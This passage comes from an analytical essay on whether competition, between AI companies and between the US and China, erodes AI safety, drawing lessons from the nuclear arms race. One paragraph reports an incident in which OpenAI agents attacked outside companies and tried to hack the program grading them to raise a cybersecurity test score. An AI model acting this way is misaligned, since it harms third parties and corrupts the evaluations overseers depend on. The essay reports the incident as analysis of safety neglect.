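The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, but this was only just statistically significant, and not in every version of the analysis. Among players who had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect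 was slightly in the opposite direction. Because the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them.

A team that included both researchers repeated the game with AI players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares 420 records of play, 60 from each of seven language models, with 340 from the human experiment. People played Unsafe in 56 per cent of the first five rounds. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

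Most of the models were also much more uniform than people. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, but nearly all the games by the two Claude models fell into two. Some models responded strongly to the level of risk, while people hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

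These results do not measure how cautious the models are in general, because telling models to act as a bold character instead of a timid one raised the rate of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model may also play without understanding the game. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. In small trials with three to five players, two OpenAI models did not become steadily more reckless as the number of players increased.

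The experiments provide little direct evidence about how states behave. The participants were individuals playing for modest stakes, whereas governments have advisers, intelligence services and time to negotiate. More importantly, a setback in the game hurts only the winner who took the risks. As Pham and colleagues point out, the game does not model collective harm, so it cannot test how people behave when one competitor's haste endangers everyone. Several of the formal models imply that competitors respond mainly to the size of the danger, and the experiments do give a reason to doubt this. If officials behave like the participants, they may respond more to what their rival has just done than to the danger, and then both haste and restraint could spread.

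### When racing is an equilibrium

"Racing" in the table means cutting safety, deploying early or developing at full speed, depending on the model. Racing and restraint can both be equilibria under the same conditions. This happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model when *h* is between the two cutoffs, and in Roussel and colleagues' model when *C* is between the two thresholds.

| Model | Racing is an equilibrium if | Racing is not an equilibrium if |
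|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, with public capabilities and no luck | The leader's advantage in capability is smaller than enmity | The advantage is at least as large as enmity |
| Tan | The rival is about to deploy and *V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π) | *V* is below that value, or the two sides share the prize equally |
| Fudenberg and Koh, with visible progress | *h* ≤ (1 − *g*)α | *h* > (1 − *g*)α |
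| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Companies keep their findings private and an early arrival helps to win the prize | Every company publishes its findings at once |
| Roussel and colleagues, with equal rivals | *C* < (*sW*/(1 − *s*))(exp(*B*) − 1)/2 − 1 | *C* is above that value |

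## Whether states are racing to superintelligence now, and what this does to safety

In all of these models, the competitors already want to win the race, but it is less clear that governments do. American and Chinese leaders compete over export markets, chip factories and military drones, and a government could want to win all of those contests without trying to build superintelligence.

### What the American government wants

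The Trump administration describes AI development as a race. In the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan opens with a comparison to the space race. In the passage that Asia Times quotes, the prize for having the largest "AI ecosystem" is the power to set global standards, along with "broad economic and military benefits". That describes a large and profitable industry rather than a machine that would let its owner disarm everyone else.

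The congressional commission whose proposal Katzke and Futerman criticised wanted a Manhattan Project for AI. Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but that programme's purpose is to help government laboratories use AI for scientific research.

In September 2026, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This makes official vocabulary less helpful, because a federal document about "Super Intelligence" may now be about something as ordinary as a chatbot on a government website.

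American policy on chips is better evidence of rivalry, because it costs American companies sales. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. But in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. A government convinced that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage would probably not let its main rival buy chips for building one.

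### What the Chinese government wants

Chinese leaders also want to lead in AI, but their plans are mostly about using it. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 aim to spread AI through science, industry, public services and government, and set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for AI agents and devices by 2027. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. This focus on applications fits the doubts about superintelligence that IAPS noticed among influential people in China.

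Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that general AI was only the beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The Chinese state has considerable influence over such companies and could adopt their goal, perhaps without announcing it, so the public documents are only moderate evidence that it has not.

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Beijing evidently regards some AI as too valuable or too dangerous to export freely. But the draft exempts technology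 that is already public, and Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download. A government that expected one model to decide the balance of power would have a strong reason to stop developers from publishing them.

### The gap in computing power

An all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first would need a vast number of chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings that house them. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, used such photographs to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia.

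They identified the cooling units on the buildings and estimated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. The total for four buildings was 286 megawatts, and three of them were already running. They inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the site was using about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the Huawei site, based on the central estimate.

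Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028. They thought only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth were likely to match or slightly exceed it. By their figures, Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and each does about 0.76 times the work of an H100. All of these chips together would equal roughly 690,000 H100s, or about three-fifths of Colossus 2.

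China trails the United States by much less in electricity than in chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates the power capacity of all data centres, including those that do not run AI, at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and attributes much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up to American export controls. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it catch up. Cheap electricity makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but China would still need to obtain enough of them.

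These comparisons probably make China look weaker than it is. Nvidia sells to the whole world, Huawei is not China's only supplier, and Chinese companies can rent computers abroad.

The gap between the models is also narrower. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A follower can copy methods the leader had to discover, so it needs fewer chips to reach the same point. This matters for safety because, in the 2013 model, how cautious the leader can be depends on its lead in capability, not on how much hardware it owns. Chips could matter more later if AI takes over AI research, because the number of chips a country has would then limit how many artificial researchers it can run.

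### A race between states or between companies

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. He argues that the superpowers' rivalry makes the companies behave worse.

Others accept that China is a serious competitor without assuming that its government has decided to race. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and try to negotiate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he says development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless. He would not need the second condition if the Party's determination were already obvious.

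The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence that China was racing to build general AI, and that American talk of such a race could help to start one. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. These questions are close to Fearon's objections, and the American policy documents do not answer them.

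In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a few technology companies in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". This emphasis on money fits the public record best. Most of the leading developers are American companies, and they are closest to superintelligence. The US government wants them to stay ahead of China and tries to deny China chips. The Chinese government has published no comparable commitment to building superintelligence first.

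This could still lead to a state race to superintelligence. American officials who believe that China is racing may act accordingly even if it isn't, and Chinese officials who read their speeches may respond in kind. Gubrud warned of much the same thing with nanotechnology.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Competition has already affected the rules that AI companies write for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards that its most dangerous models require. Since April 2025, it has also said that OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

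Anthropic's policy has changed more. In September 2023, the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It foresaw loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover any developer about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone. The company did say it would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

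People in China know this reasoning too. Fudan University in Shanghai has published a summary of a proposal for a conditional pause. Under the proposal, laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, because one that stopped alone would fall behind its "market competitors" without making the world safer.

These clauses show that companies expect competition to weaken their safeguards, and Anthropic's revision withdrew a commitment for that reason. Neither shows how much competition has reduced safety work.

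### Shorter tests and unmet promises

Reports about OpenAI come closer to showing that. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, and it named Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

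Automation could explain some of the difference, since a set of test questions that would take a person weeks to run can take a machine an hour. But automated tests protect less well against dangers that testers find only by trying things nobody thought to include.

Spending on safety is harder to measure than testing time. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that safety accounted for about 2 per cent of published AI research, but the estimate leaves out unpublished work inside companies. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to controlling superintelligence. Jan Leike, who helped lead the work, resigned the following year and said his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, while safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Governments themselves spend little on testing. Ferguson puts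 the budget of the American government's centre for AI standards at $10 million, less than some leading companies pay a single senior researcher.

These figures don't show what a company would have spent without rivals. Even a company with no competitors might neglect safety, because it would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* a swarm of agents that went after targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. This is evidence of neglect, but Basu does not say whether fear of a rival was the reason.

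OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

By then, Anthropic had begun to call for a coordinated slowdown, but not everyone believed it was sincere. In June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead", as *Scientific American* reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. After Anthropic made temporary changes of pace that summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify and that covered every leading company.

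On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

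Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly understates the effect. The delay applies to one training run, and the company's other research continues.

Lifland expects a larger effect from another experiment that Anthropic announced at the same time. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. If developers did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, his median estimate is that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The effect is larger because the wait slows the process that speeds up research, and does so each time a better model appears.

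Two or three days is a fair estimate of how much the pause slows AI. How much safer it makes the next model depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks and the extra staff, which nobody outside the company can judge yet.

The delay is still evidence against the strongest version of the argument, in which competition leaves no room for caution. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had gone public only eleven days earlier, in the largest share offering on record. Its new shareholders had strong reasons to want speed. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

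But in both the 2013 racing model and the one by Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader can hold back and still win. Karpf had described Anthropic in September as the company that was winning, so its delay is much what those models would predict. A voluntary delay by a company in third place, with no accident to prompt it, would be harder to reconcile with them.

### Whether rivalry between states is to blame

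Most of the evidence about policies and tests concerns competition between companies, and the time gaps that Amodei gives help to explain why. A company that waits six weeks may lose its place to an American competitor a few months behind, but it will probably still be ahead of every Chinese developer. China becomes the main obstacle to delays longer than the American lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead is much shorter than that.

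Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, gives both kinds of reason. He writes that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom". He is willing to slow down for the sake of safety, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he rejects stopping altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". China is one of his reasons for not slowing down more.

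Rivalry between states has a clearer influence on governments. In May 2026, Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before their release. Ferguson quotes him as explaining that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that". On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful new models for review 30 days before release. Two months earlier, the White House had urged Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI, and to stop US state laws from undermining a national strategy of "global AI dominance".

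The postponed order is the best-documented case of a government weakening a safety measure in the name of a race with China. But China may not have been the real reason. Politico attributed the postponement to opposition from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. Some people in the industry would prefer fewer rules in any case, and find China a useful argument. The political group Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, has raised more than $125 million and argues that AI rules would help China gain "global AI superiority". Since 2023, China has itself required companies to pass a government security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, although these checks are largely about political content.

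To find out whether rivalry between states makes companies cut safety, researchers would need cases where that rivalry changed but competition between companies did not. Changes in chip controls come close. If fear of China hurries American developers, researchers should see them test for longer after tighter controls have lengthened their lead over China, and for less time after looser controls have shortened it. Researchers could also compare how companies respond to a strong Chinese release and to an equally strong American one. Internal records would be stronger evidence if they showed managers dropping a planned precaution because of a Chinese model when no American competitor was close.

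When government officials cite China as a reason to reject a safety rule, it would be useful to see whether they change their minds once China adopts the same rule. If they still object, China was probably not their main reason.

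## The nuclear race

Twice in the twentieth century, the American government rushed to build nuclear weapons because it mistakenly believed a dictatorship was ahead. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, compared the two cases in 2022. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany never made a comparable effort. After 1957, the United States rushed to build long-range missiles because of a "missile gap" that did not exist. Belfield wanted to warn anyone who might call for a crash programme to build general AI before a rival does.

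### The fear of a German bomb

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and Germany had a uranium project by the time war broke out. American work started slowly. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the United States spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

Fear of Germany helped bring about that change. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Wellerstein (2015) uses American scientists' memos to show that they were most afraid in mid-1942, just as they were moving from research to production. In June of that year, Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence reports to go on and assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own.

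The Germans had seen the same possibilities but thought a bomb would be much harder to build. By 1941 their leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, had concluded that a bomb was feasible in principle but would take many years, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). A review the following winter found that Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to affect the war. *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* describes how the army then handed the project to a civilian research council. When Heisenberg met the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in June 1942, they only confirmed the earlier decision, according to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*.

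Historians disagree about what the German scientists were trying to do. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, called their work a real weapons programme, run by people who knew what they were doing. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that Germany never started one, because its scientists never worked out how a bomb would function and nobody asked them to. Both agree that Germany made no industrial effort to build a bomb. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole German project cost 10 million marks, or about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion.

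The Americans' early fear was still reasonable. Popp and colleagues calculate that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940, although the odds would have been poor. Nobody in Washington could have known in 1941 that Germany would not make such an effort.

The better question is why the project continued once the evidence had changed. Wellerstein describes the Allies as learning the truth gradually:

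- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere.
- In January 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained.
- In June 1944, the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told congressmen that the United States had been in a serious race with Germany. Four months earlier he had told some of them that it probably still was.
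- In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies to search German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

The Allies may have learned even earlier that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. A 1986 book claimed that the spy Paul Rosbaud told Britain so in 1942, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* acknowledges that the claim is thinly documented.

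Groves was in a difficult position, because finding no sign of a German bomb project did not prove there wasn't one. But Wellerstein also thinks the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because a German bomb was so unacceptable that even a slight chance of one could justify almost anything.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, was the only scientist to leave when the German threat faded. By Rotblat's own account, in *Rotblat Account*, he had a shock in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers told him not to discuss his reasons, and he agreed to give out that he was worried about his wife in Poland. (Wellerstein notes that a biographer has suggested other motives.)

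Rotblat later asked why his colleagues had stayed. Most often, they said they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

A mistaken belief about Germany helped to start the Manhattan Project, but by late 1944 the people in charge had other uses in mind for the bomb, and a huge organisation was close to finishing it. A government may therefore carry on even after it discovers that its rival is not racing.

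Belfield estimates that the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. He suggests that international control might have been easier if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* offers a less hopeful but equally untestable guess that without the project, the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at once.

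### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American missiles were still failing on the launch pad. A government-appointed panel, the Gaither committee, warned in November that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

An official forecast in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* set out three possible Soviet missile programmes. Under the fastest, Soviet planners could be highly confident by about mid-1961 that their first salvo would severely damage most American bomber bases. The table compares later estimates with the number of missiles the Soviet Union actually had.

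| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1960 | about 200 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | about 50 |
| US Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number | 4 |

The 1960 figures come from Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study published by the CIA. The September 1961 figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret estimate since made public. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian John Prados points out that the true number, four, never appeared in any American estimate.

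Bird and Bird blame the mistaken belief in a missile gap on Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence and biased analysis. The Air Force predicted the most Soviet missiles, and stood to gain the most money if Congress agreed. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that until 1960 the official forecasts gave how many missiles the Soviets could build, which people confused with how many they probably would build. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the supposed gap to attack President Eisenhower. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

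Satellite photographs eventually showed that the missiles did not exist. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. Analysts still needed another year of pictures, because they had to check everywhere the Soviets might have put the missiles.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in these years. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalls that he worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there and that his colleagues believed they were saving the world. He did not join the pension scheme because he did not expect to live to collect it. When he learned in 1961 that the Soviets had four missiles and the United States about forty, he realized that he and his colleagues had misjudged Soviet aims as well as missile numbers. Khrushchev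 had passed up his only chance to gain the ability to disarm the United States, so he probably was not planning to conquer the world as Hitler had. Ellsberg wrote that they had been "working conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem".

The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy, by then president, asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why the country needed so many when the Soviets had so few. According to the historian Timothy Naftali, the answer was political, because nobody wanted to be responsible if the Soviets started a large programme and were ahead four years later.

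Belfield says the Soviets decided against a build-up in 1958, but the declassified estimates suggest they only postponed it. In 1961, American analysts thought Moscow had chosen to deploy very few of its clumsy first missiles and wait for a better model. State Department records show that by October 1963 they believed the Soviets had 105 to 120 working ICBM launchers. The Soviet Union also had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles in 1961, most within reach of Western Europe. The rivalry was therefore real, and the mistake was about who was ahead and how fast the other side was moving. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviets would have built as many missiles if the Americans had built fewer.

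Correcting the mistake was also dangerous. In October 1961, a senior Pentagon official publicly announced that the United States was well ahead. Naftali believes that this frightened Khrushchev into pressuring the United States around the world, which led to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Kennedy had a private channel to Khrushchev, and Naftali finds it odd that nobody suggested using it instead.

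Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The Germans thought the Americans were extremely unlikely to build a bomb, and American officials later expected the Soviets to need much longer than the four years they took. Belfield also mentions that when President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

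### Whether haste made nuclear weapons less safe

The best-known safety question of the Manhattan Project was whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised it in 1942. At a high enough temperature, nitrogen nuclei in the air could fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction spreading. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen. In a fuller report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that hot air would always lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, even on pessimistic assumptions. Their report is dated August 1946, a year after the first three nuclear explosions, but they still thought the argument was complicated enough to deserve more work.

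Competition does not seem to have made this check worse. A few theorists could do it on paper while everyone else carried on, so it delayed the project by almost no time. In the 2013 racing model's terms, even a hurried team had no reason to skip this precaution. Secrecy did limit the number of people who could look for mistakes. The project also had a deadline, because President Truman wanted the result of the first test by the time he met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945. By then Germany had surrendered, and the pressure came from diplomacy and the war with Japan.

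The cost and delay were reason enough to stop the German nuclear project. Fear of a shared disaster may also have helped, though this suggestion rests on what Speer wrote long after the war. He recalled that Heisenberg had been unable to promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star.

On 1 March 1954, American scientists got a different calculation wrong. They expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, to release as much energy as about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released as much as 15 million. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which the designers had expected to contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands, where people waited two days or more for evacuation,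 and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

The United States was testing such a bomb in 1954 because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. It wanted a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, and the Soviets had tested a device with similar fuel the previous August. It is less clear that rivalry caused the error. A slower programme might have first measured how lithium-7 behaves, but scientists with no rivals also overlook things. The commanders fired the bomb after the wind forecast had worsened, and that decision had no obvious connection to the Soviet Union.

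Competition contributed more directly to the accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air, killing three of its eight crew. One bomb came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. In a 1969 memo that stayed secret for decades, the weapons engineer Parker Jones concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

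A structural failure in the wing caused the crash. But the bombs were in the air because the Air Force kept some armed bombers flying, so that a surprise missile attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The supposed missile gap had made such an attack especially frightening, and the estimate showing how few missiles the Soviets had did not come until September, eight months after the crash. The United States ended these flights after armed B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The rivalry continued, but by then the United States had many missiles in submarines and underground silos that could survive an attack, so it could be more careful.

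The Soviet plutonium works at Mayak, in the Urals, is the clearest evidence that haste compromised safety. During the war, Groves had worried that the Germans might use forced labour and ignore safety precautions to get plutonium sooner, as Popp and colleagues mention. The Soviets did both. Prisoners helped build the plant, workers received enormous radiation doses, and from 1949 the managers poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers drank from. Stalin's determination to end the American monopoly was a major reason for the hurry. But his government also cared little for its citizens' lives, and a waste tank at Mayak exploded in 1957, long after the monopoly had ended.

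These accidents mostly harmed people near the weapons. None was the kind of hazard the race argument describes, in which one competitor's mistake destroys everyone. Nuclear explosions might have posed such a hazard by igniting the atmosphere, but it turned out that they do not ignite it.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* uses this period to challenge people who want to win a race to general AI, asking what the winner would do before its rivals caught up. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union, but American leaders were never likely to do that and tried to negotiate instead.

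In March 1946, a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, proposed an international authority to own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. No country would be allowed its own uranium plant, so inspectors would not have to judge whether a plant was for power or for bombs. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added that violators must face punishment and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it.

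The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should make the first concession. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before discussing controls. The American plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while its rival was still armed, while the Soviet proposal required the United States to give up its advantage in return for a promise to discuss controls later.

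On 30 December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan. Ten countries voted in favour, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a Soviet veto in the Security Council would have blocked it. Five days earlier, Soviet scientists had started their first nuclear reactor.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe emphasise America's lack of interest in making the plan work, while the historian John Lewis Gaddis emphasises Stalin's distrust. The United States did little to reassure him, and tested two atomic bombs at Bikini during the talks. But Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and there is little sign that better terms would have made him stop, though they might have shown whether he could be persuaded.

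### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, who in October unanimously opposed a crash programme.

Six of the eight advisers at the meeting thought the United States should never build such a weapon, because its only use would be to kill civilians on a vast scale. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to promise not to build one either. They argued that the promise would not depend on trust, because a country that broke it would eventually have to test its bomb, other countries would probably detect the explosion, and the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

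Truman did not try this. On 31 January 1950, he asked three senior advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice, and the meeting was over in minutes. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness. Sakharov had begun work on the bomb in 1948, before the United States decided to build one. If he was right about Stalin, a promise not to build it would probably have failed. The American weapons scientist Herbert York accepted that the Soviets might have gone ahead, but argued that the United States could have waited safely because it had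 many more atomic bombs and could have built a hydrogen bomb soon after detecting a Soviet test. York's argument is persuasive because it does not depend on Soviet goodwill, but it applies only when a country can survive coming second, as it could with hydrogen bombs.

### What made later treaties possible

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without signing a treaty. In September 1961, the Soviet Union suddenly resumed with a long series of tests that it must have prepared in advance, and the United States followed two weeks later. Yet in August 1963, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

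By then, Castle Bravo had made people around the world afraid of fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. The treaty was also easy to check, because a country could detect explosions in the air from outside its rival's borders. Underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year. The Soviets would accept no more than three, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. Both countries went on using underground tests to develop new weapons. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb the following year.

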